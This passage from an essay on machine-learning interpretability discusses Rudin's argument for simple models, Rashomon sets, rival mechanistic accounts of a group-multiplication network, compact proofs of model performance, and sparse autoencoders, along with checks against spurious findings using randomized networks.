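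The theorems don't settle whether explanations of a model's internal mechanism are informative. Günther and colleagues treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs, so two networks that give the same outputs for the same inputs count as the same model, even if they work differently inside. An engineer who reads a network's parameters and finds that it ignores postcodes has learned something about how it treats every applicant. The theorems don't rule out such discoveries, but they also don't show that a large network has a mechanism anyone could describe briefly.

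### Rudin's case for interpretable models

If a short explanation of $f$ is worth much only when $f$ is simple, the lender might as well start with a simple model, as Rudin recommends. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. If interpretable models usually predicted much worse, most black boxes would meet this condition and the proposal would change little.

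Leo Breiman, the statistician who invented random forests, believed that simple models predict less accurately. In a 2001 paper he called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma", and graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. He also observed that many very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes.

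In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that Breiman's second observation undermines his first, because if there are many good models, some are likely to be simple. Rudin also thinks Breiman looked at the wrong simple models. Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 program that chooses splits by rules of thumb and never optimizes the tree as a whole. Computers can now find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, so GAMs qualify as well as linear formulas.

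Bruce Hoadley had already reported evidence for this from lending in his comment on Breiman's paper. Hoadley designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score. He found that every model with between 27 and 36 inputs did equally well on test data, and that his interpretable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception. Rudin similarly found that complex methods did no better than logistic regression at predicting fires and explosions in New York's manholes.

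### When does a Rashomon set contain a simple model?

The Rashomon set consists of all the models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose average loss on the data, $\hat{L}$, is within $\theta$ of that of the best model $\hat{f}$:

$$\hat{R}(\mathcal{F},\theta)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\hat{L}(f)\le\hat{L}(\hat{f})+\theta\}$$

If the best model is wrong about 20% of borrowers and $\theta$ is 0.01, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that is wrong about at most 21%. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the model class.

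Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, illustrate why a high ratio of good models to all models should make it more likely that a simple model is good. Suppose there are 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and someone picks 526 at random to be the "simple" ones. The chance that at least one simple model is good is about 99.5%. If only 0.1% of all models were good, there would need to be 5,156 simple models for the same chance.

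Real ratios are far lower than this. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that even large Rashomon sets, which allow five percentage points of error, make up only about $10^{-39}$ of the class. At that ratio, a random selection would need more than $10^{39}$ simple models. Semenova and colleagues present the random selection only as an artificial example, since nobody chooses simple models that way.

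Their main argument is geometric. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within distance $\delta$ of it, and the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius $\delta$, meaning a model and every model within $\delta$ of it. The simple model nearest the centre then lies inside the ball, so it is good too. If the set contains several such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least that many good simple models.

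Much of the conclusion is already in the assumption. If every complex model has a close simple neighbour, and neighbours have similar losses, then the best complex model has a fairly good simple neighbour, however many other good models there are. The size of the Rashomon set, the set of good models, matters because it determines how close the neighbour has to be. If the set contains wide balls, the neighbour can be farther away, which allows a coarser, simpler class.

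Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that noise in the outcomes makes the sets of good models large. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on illness, job loss and other events that can't be predicted from an application form. This noise makes a model's measured loss more variable, so complex models do worse on new data than on the data they were trained on. Analysts notice this and switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share are good.

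A calculation shows another way noise helps. Suppose a complex model is wrong about 10% of borrowers and a simple one about 14%. If chance events reverse 20% of the outcomes at random, their error rates become

$$\begin{aligned}0.10\times0.8+0.90\times0.2&=26.0\%\\ 0.14\times0.8+0.86\times0.2&=28.4\%\end{aligned}$$

The gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2.4, so with $\theta=0.03$ the simple model, which was outside the Rashomon set, is now inside it. Reported rates of wrong labels in real data sets range from 8% to 38.5%, according to Semenova and colleagues.

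The experiments support this picture. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. On 19 data sets, simpler model classes had higher Rashomon ratios. In the earlier study, as the researchers allowed more complex models, the training error on all 52 data sets first fell and then levelled off, after which extra complexity mostly added bad models.

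Many methods can also do well on data with little noise. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with almost no noise in its labels, on which nearly any method does well. But the argument doesn't apply everywhere. Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, where the input usually determines the right answer.

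### Choosing from the set

Until recently, a lender could know that a good simple tree probably existed and still be unable to find it. With only 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about $8.4\times10^{18}$ trees of depth four, and the exact methods for listing the good ones can take exponential time. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, estimates the quality of each possible split by quickly completing the tree beneath it, and discards splits that seem too poor. It finds almost all the good trees, known as the Rashomon set, orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, and the computation per good tree grows only polynomially.

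The lender can then search the list for a tree that also meets another requirement, such as ignoring postcodes. This makes Rudin's proposal more practical, but it doesn't provide the proof the proposal requires. If PRAXIS finds no good tree, it may have missed one, or a good GAM may exist instead.

A long list also makes a refusal harder to explain to the applicant, because two trees with the same overall accuracy can give different decisions about her, for different reasons. The lender's tree shows exactly how it reached its decision. But if another tree on the list would have accepted her, she was refused partly because the lender chose this one, and the tree doesn't show that.

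### Interpretable language models

Even in language models, designers can make part of the model interpretable with a modest loss of accuracy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. Just before its output, the model passes its calculations through a layer tied to more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. The last step is a sum, so an engineer can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a word.

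On average benchmark scores, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of interpretability from the effect of less training. For a better test, the researchers trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

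Unlike Rudin's index card, this approach still uses a large network to work out which concepts apply, and part of each prediction goes through a channel that has no labels. The result suggests that a model's final step can be explained accurately with little loss of predictive accuracy, but it doesn't show that the whole model could be made simple.

### Watson and Floridi's two replies

Watson and Floridi reply to Rudin that there is no guarantee the Rashomon set includes an interpretable model. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which they acknowledge also applies to black boxes. They conclude that people should be open to models of any kind when performance matters most.

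They are right that there is no guarantee, but the theorem adds little, because it averages over all possible patterns, while Rudin's claim concerns noisy tables of data about people and equipment. The evidence from Hoadley and from Semenova and colleagues is more relevant to such data. The reply is stronger for medical images, where a lender's experience with scorecards doesn't apply.

Watson and Floridi also reply that companies keep models secret. Even if a firm used a short rule list, it could withhold the rules as intellectual property, and outsiders would have to treat it as a black box. This is a good reason to keep developing methods that need only a model's outputs. It is weaker as an objection to Rudin, because secrecy can be remedied by disclosure, which Watson and Floridi themselves want, to independent auditors bound by confidentiality. Disclosure would also achieve more with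 a rule list, which an auditor could read in a minute, than with a network of fifty million parameters.

### Relying on a model without an explanation

Some philosophers think tested performance can be enough to justify using a model without an explanation. In 2019 Alex John London argued that medicine has long accepted treatments on this basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it relieved pain, and theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, verifying that a system gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it produces them.

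John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that demanding explanations from algorithms is a double standard. As Watson and Floridi summarize the argument, people are bad at explaining their own decisions, yet society accredits judges and doctors based on their records. Requiring more of an algorithm could keep a better service from the people who need it.

Watson and Floridi answer that the higher standard is an opportunity. It is very hard to prove that a loan officer discriminated if the officer denies it, whereas the right tools could identify the true reasons for a model's decision. Their answer depends on having such tools, and Günther and colleagues prove that several popular ones don't qualify without further guarantees. It is still possible to change one input and run the model again, which is the simplest test and can't be done with a loan officer.

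London's argument and the one from double standards may justify a lender in relying on $f$, but its accuracy doesn't explain its decisions. "The model is right about 92% of applicants" is true whether an applicant is accepted or refused, so it doesn't explain why she got one decision rather than the other. Nor does it show what would happen if she earned more. Similarly, clinical experience justified prescribing aspirin, but doctors couldn't explain how it worked until 1971, when John Vane showed that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, which are involved in pain and inflammation.

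A good record justifies reliance only where future cases resemble the test cases. The horse classifier passed a proper test but would have failed on photographs without copyright tags. Clinical trials protect against some failures of this kind because they measure what happens to patients who take the drug, while a lender's test usually measures predictions about old loans.

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) takes a position between demanding a full account and accepting none. People usually justify decisions by citing beliefs and aims, without describing anyone's brain. Zerilli follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that the easiest way to predict a chess computer is to treat it as a player who knows the rules and wants to win. Similarly, a loan decision might be explained by saying that the system took the applicant's income to be too low for the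 loan and aims to avoid defaults. Zerilli holds that such an explanation is often enough to judge whether a decision was justified, even if nothing inside the network corresponds to a belief, as long as it tracks how the system behaves. An applicant could test whether it does by asking for a smaller loan.

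## Can simplicity decide between rival accounts of how a network works?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want to identify the steps a network carries out, not just describe its behaviour. They can disagree about those steps even when the network is tiny. In 2023, two teams analysed the same kind of network, trained on the same task, and reported different steps.

### Two accounts of one network

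The network receives two shuffles of five cards and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as one followed by the other. There are 120 possible shuffles, and together with the rule for combining them they form what mathematicians call a group. Each neuron in the network's single hidden layer adds a number that depends on one shuffle to a number that depends on the other, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network scores each of the 120 possible answers with a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs and picks the one with the highest score.

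According to Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, the network turns each shuffle into a matrix (a square table of numbers), multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. Adding hours on a clock is a simpler task of the same kind, and there the matrices are rotations. Five hours is a turn of 150° and nine hours a turn of 270°. Together they make 420°, which leaves the hand at 60°, or two o'clock. If $\rho(a)$ is the matrix for $a$, the score of a possible answer $c$ is

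$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)=2\cos\big(30^\circ\times(a+b-c)\big)$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For five hours plus nine, the answer 2 scores 2, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score about 1.73. The main matrices for five-card shuffles have four rows and four columns, but the scoring works in the same way. Two of the score patterns that this theory allows accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. When Chughtai and colleagues kept only those two patterns, the loss on test data fell by 70%.

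Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, argue that the network sorts shuffles into cosets, which in the simplest case are sets of shuffles that agree about one card. Suppose a neuron checks whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place $i$. The second shuffle moves whatever card is in some place $j$ to place 1. The card from place 5 therefore ends up in place 1 exactly when $i=j$. The neuron adds one number for $i$ and one for $j$:

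| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if this is $i$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Number if this is $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The sum is zero exactly when $i=j$. A negative sum also gives an output of zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, and the answers together identify the shuffle.

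Stander and colleagues tested the coset and matrix accounts by altering trained networks. Reversing the signs of the numbers for one shuffle cut accuracy to 0%, but reversing them for both shuffles left it at 100%. When they made each neuron output the absolute value of its sum, the loss fell from about $2\times10^{-6}$ to $4\times10^{-13}$. The coset account explains this drop, because a single neuron's output then distinguishes zero from every other sum. Stander and colleagues say the matrix account doesn't predict it. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They attribute the score patterns that Chughtai and colleagues saw to the network's counting of shared cosets.

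### A third account

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described the individual neurons correctly. In their account, with four cards, the matrices move the corners of a tetrahedron onto one another, with one corner for each card. Each neuron responds to where the two shuffles send particular corners. All the shuffles that send a corner to the same place form a coset and have the same effect on the neuron, and the matrices determine where the corners can go. With five cards, the corners become five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

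Wu and colleagues explained how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account had done. They found that a complete set has a neuron for every pair of corners, with closely matched weights, so five corners need 25 neurons. This explained why the networks in the earlier data learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, although either kind would work for five-card shuffles. The common kind needs at least five corners, while the rare kind needs at least ten and therefore 100 neurons. Training therefore seems to favour the mechanism that needs fewer neurons, at least in this family of networks. The experiments on simplicity bias did not provide such evidence about mechanisms because they measured only tables of outputs.

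Later work supports part of this account. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied similar networks whose neurons square their sums. It proved that, with probability 1, training drives each neuron to a single kind of matrix. The theorem covers any finite group but doesn't establish that neurons respond to cosets. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with unifying the two accounts.

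Choosing the shorter account would have been a mistake here. Wu and colleagues' account is longer than either of its predecessors because it contains both and adds a description of how the neurons combine. They judged it better because it allowed them to prove more about the networks with less computation.

### Explanations as short proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) test an account of a network by using it to prove that the network answers correctly on at least a certain percentage of inputs. Someone with no understanding of the network could prove this by running it on every input and counting the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. A guarantee of at least 0% is trivial to prove but uninformative. A good account should allow a proof that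 is much shorter than brute force but still guarantees a high percentage.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and name the largest. They found that a transformer of this kind pays more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and then copies the numbers it attends to. The brute-force proof has to check all $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, sequences. A shorter proof analyses attention and copying separately and uses the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so it checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. Still shorter proofs use more of the account:

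| Proof | Arithmetical operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Attention and copying analysed separately | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof that uses more of the account | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and gives up less than five percentage points. The third gives up much more because a proof has to allow for the worst case. If an account treats part of the network as noise, the proof must assume that the noise does as much damage as possible.

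Bob's formula for the cat photograph is the brute-force proof in another form. By this measure, an account is simple if it reduces the work a verifying program has to do, even if the account takes several pages to write down.

To compare the accounts of the shuffling network, Wu and colleagues wrote programs that work in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the account exactly.
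2. Find the margin by which its score for the right answer beats its score for any wrong one.
3. Put an upper limit on how far that margin could shrink because the real network's scores differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs of shuffles for which the margin is larger than this limit.

If the margin is 5 and each score can be off by as much as 2, the margin can shrink by at most 4, so the real network must also give the right answer. If each score can be off by as much as 3, the margin could shrink by 6, so the program can't count that pair even if the network gets it right.

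On 100 trained networks, the brute-force proof took 2.20 seconds on average and guaranteed 100% accuracy. The new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% on average, while the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons carry out the multiplication, so their account gave no useful guarantee either. The time saved is modest but grows with the size of the task. Six cards can be shuffled in 720 ways, six times as many as five cards, so with the same number of neurons the brute-force proof would take about 216 times as long and the proof from the new account about 36 times as long.

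The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the rest. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks where the proofs had failed, they found that many did not fit their account, for instance because they had no neurons for some pairs of corners. In the 55% of networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against an account than a high guarantee is for it. Wu and colleagues wrote the proof for their rivals' account themselves, and they admit that a better proof might exist. But their criticism of the earlier experiments is strong, because they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that they knew could not work by cosets alone and got similar results.

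Gross and colleagues identify noise as the main obstacle to applying such proofs to large networks, because the worst-case errors build up from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, $K$ is the most by which a layer can magnify an error, and $t$ is the new error that each layer may add, then

$$\varepsilon_l\le K\varepsilon_{l-1}+t$$

With $K=2$, $t=0.1$ and no error at the start, the limit on the error after ten layers is 102.3, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a program that describes the activity in all of a network's layers with one shared list of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the method gave an informative guarantee within a single layer but not for the whole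 model.

### Many circuits in one small network

The account by Wu and colleagues included both of its rivals, but some rivals can't be combined. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to detect when exactly one of two inputs is true. A lender's model would perform the same task if it refused applicants who had only their home or only their bank in the UK. A network could do this by checking for "at least one, but not both", or for "the first only, or the second only".

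The network was small enough for the researchers to list every circuit in it, meaning every part that connects the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits got every answer right. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of these circuits as logical steps, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In a second test, they changed values inside the network and checked whether the output changed as each of two proposed algorithms predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and between them they fitted the network in 159 different places.

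There are so many readings partly because the first test is easy to pass. Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so many readings will fit, and a circuit that works alone isn't necessarily the one the whole network relies on. The number of readings fell when the researchers trained a network on several tasks at once, though only up to four tasks. But the second test is much stricter and still did not pick out one algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to about 910,000.

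Méloux and colleagues doubt that Occam's razor could decide between rival explanations of a network. They question whether a completely different explanation should be dismissed because it has one more node, and report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes underspecification, where the evidence is too thin to tell several accounts apart, from overdetermination, where the network contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the output. Allowing only minimal explanations reduces the number of candidates in the first case, but can leave out a working pathway in the second. Suppose two separate groups of neurons in the lender's network can each cause a refusal when an applicant's debts are heavy. The shortest sufficient account mentions only one of them. If an engineer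 switched off that group to stop the network from penalizing debt, the other would still cause it to refuse the same applicants. The correct account is longer because it includes both groups, and the engineer could discover it by switching them off separately and then together.

### Simplicity among the explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who want common criteria for choosing between such accounts, open their paper with the dispute over the shuffling network. An account must first be valid, which means that it describes the network itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, traces a causal chain from input to output, and makes predictions that could turn out false. Researchers can then compare valid accounts on their explanatory virtues, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The three they consider most important for choosing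 are simplicity, fruitfulness (success in predicting new data) and being hard to vary.

Several of the other virtues have formulas too. Co-explanation measures how much better an account predicts a set of observations together than it predicts each one separately:

$$\log_2\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{P(x_1\mid E)\times\dots\times P(x_n\mid E)}$$

In the auditor's test of four invented applicants, the hypothesis that the model uses income alone gave the whole pattern of decisions a probability of 1/2. It also gave each individual decision a probability of 1/2, so the pattern would have a probability of 1/16 if the decisions were independent. The first probability is 8 times the second, so the hypothesis has a co-explanation of $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits.

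The idea that good explanations are hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. If someone can adjust an explanation to fit any awkward result, its success means little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$hv(E)=\log \text{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

Here $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that the explanation $E$ assigns to the observed data, and $k(E)$ is the complexity of $E$. At a local maximum, no small edit to the explanation raises the score.

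Suppose an explanation of the lender's network takes 20 bits to state. It predicts 100 decisions with 95% confidence each and gets 95 right. Its log accuracy in base 2 is −28.6, and subtracting the 20 bits gives a score of −48.6. An engineer could add an exception for one applicant whose decision it got wrong. This would raise the probability of that decision from 0.05 to 0.95, improving log accuracy by 4.2 bits, but naming one applicant out of 100 takes 6.6 bits. The score would fall to −51.0, so the engineer should not add the exception. Now suppose a general exception for people with no debts took 10 bits and corrected four mistakes. Log accuracy would improve by 17 bits, and the score would rise to −41.6. In that case the original explanation was not at a local maximum, and the engineer should adopt the longer one.

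Testing small edits to an explanation can distinguish a real improvement from an excuse, but it can't decide between very different explanations. A few small edits can't turn the matrix account of the shuffling network into the coset account, so both could be local maxima. Comparing their scores directly would favor one, but the score is then equivalent to a Bayesian log probability with a prior that halves for every extra bit in the explanation. The result would depend on the language used to count the bits and on whether that prior is justified.

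Ayonrinde and Jaburi also apply their criteria to the complete record of a network's computation on an input, which is what Alice would have after working through Bob's formula. They count it as a valid explanation but not a good one. It is accurate and causal, but it compresses nothing and predicts nothing new. It isn't hard to vary either, since slightly changing one weight usually makes no difference to the network's performance. They can therefore agree with defenders of complete explanations that the record is an explanation, and still have grounds for asking Bob for a better one.

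### Counting features and counting bits

For large networks, the immediate problem is finding units in which to state an account. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the usual view, which is that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property such as "this picture contains a curve". Because there are more features than neurons, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

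A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate the features. It learns a large dictionary of features and represents each state of the first network as a combination of a few of them. Training rewards it for reconstructing the state accurately and penalizes it for using many features at once. This penalty measures simplicity by counting parts.

Counting active features ignores the size of the dictionary. Suppose one autoencoder describes a state with 10 features from a dictionary of 1,000, and another uses 8 from a dictionary of a million. If each feature's strength takes 8 bits, the lengths of the two descriptions are

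$$\begin{aligned}\log_2\tbinom{1{,}000}{10}+10\times8&\approx 78+80=158\text{ bits}\\ \log_2\tbinom{1{,}000{,}000}{8}+8\times8&\approx144+64=208\text{ bits}\end{aligned}$$

The second description has fewer parts but is longer. A penalty on the number of active features would favour it, and so encourage ever larger dictionaries in which one general feature splits into many narrow ones.

In 2024 Ayonrinde and two colleagues proposed scoring autoencoders by description length. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that this prevented unwanted splitting of features, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and led to a unique set of features. Simplicity decided between rival accounts here, but only after the researchers had chosen a code. They concede that some features in an autoencoder may have little effect on what the network does. A compact description of a network's activity can therefore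 misrepresent its mechanism.

An autoencoder is also only a stand-in for the network's own activity. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, used formal verification to limit how far the two can differ. If $H$ is the network's state and $\text{SAE}(H)$ the reconstruction, they look for the smallest $\delta$ they can prove such that

$$\max_i\big|H_i-\text{SAE}(H)_i\big|\le\delta$$

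for every state in a region around a given sentence. In the language model GPT-2, they found substantial gaps at every layer, and larger ones in the later layers. They then retrained the autoencoder for one layer to reduce the gap. The proven limit fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features fell by 81%, from about 73 to 14. The original autoencoder was therefore not on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and sparsity, and neither had to suffer for the other to improve.

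Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to a network's weights, which stay fixed, instead of its activity, which changes with every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention it as an early attempt to treat explanation as compression. In the version that Dan Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, an algorithm splits the list of all the network's parameters, $\theta$, into components that add up to the original:

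$$\theta=P_1+P_2+\dots+P_C$$

It looks for a split in which each input needs only a few components and each component is simple, meaning its matrices have low rank (roughly, few independent rows). The hope is that each component corresponds to one mechanism.

There are infinitely many ways to write a network's parameters as a sum, and each reproduces the network exactly. Because they are all equally accurate about the parameters, the choice between them depends entirely on the two simplicity requirements. If a real mechanism has high rank, the method may break it into pieces. Braun and colleagues demonstrated the method on toy networks, where they knew the mechanisms in advance and could check for such mistakes.

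### Orderly neurons and dead salmon

In some small networks, individual neurons are orderly enough to serve as units of explanation. Stander and colleagues found that more than 99% of the neurons in their shuffling networks at least loosely followed the cosets of a subgroup, and most did so almost exactly.

An account in terms of neurons needs no separate dictionary, and anyone with a copy of the network can check that its units exist. But orderly neurons aren't enough to determine how a network works. Wu and colleagues found that both teams studying the shuffling network had described its neurons correctly, yet the teams disagreed about what the neurons did together. In the experiment by Méloux and colleagues, a network with six hidden neurons could be interpreted in tens of thousands of ways.

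A neuron can also appear to have a function it does not have. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found brain regions whose activity seemed to track the emotions. Some matched by chance because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

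The paper repeats the demonstration with BERT, a language model, after setting all its parameters at random. This untrained network processed 300 film reviews. Some measures of its activity correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on that activity predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the chance correlations. The classifier's success is harder to dismiss, because different words can produce different activity even in a random network, and a classifier can learn from those differences. The activity therefore contains information about sentiment even though the network has not learned to detect it. The paper cites similar results for heatmaps, sparse autoencoders and methods that search for circuits.

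Preferring simple explanations doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. The explanation "This unit tracks whether a review is positive" is equally short whether the network is trained or untrained. The paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomized copy of the network and reporting how much the results differ. Finding a clear role for 90% of a network's neurons would be impressive if the same method found one for 20% of the neurons in a randomized copy, but much less so if it found one for 80%. Researchers can also randomize only some of the layers to find out which ones matter.

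Compact proofs have this protection built in. An untrained shuffling network would be right about once in 120 tries, so no valid proof could guarantee 95% accuracy for it, however plausible the account behind the proof. Nobody can yet write such proofs for whole language models, so a randomized copy is the more practical test for them.
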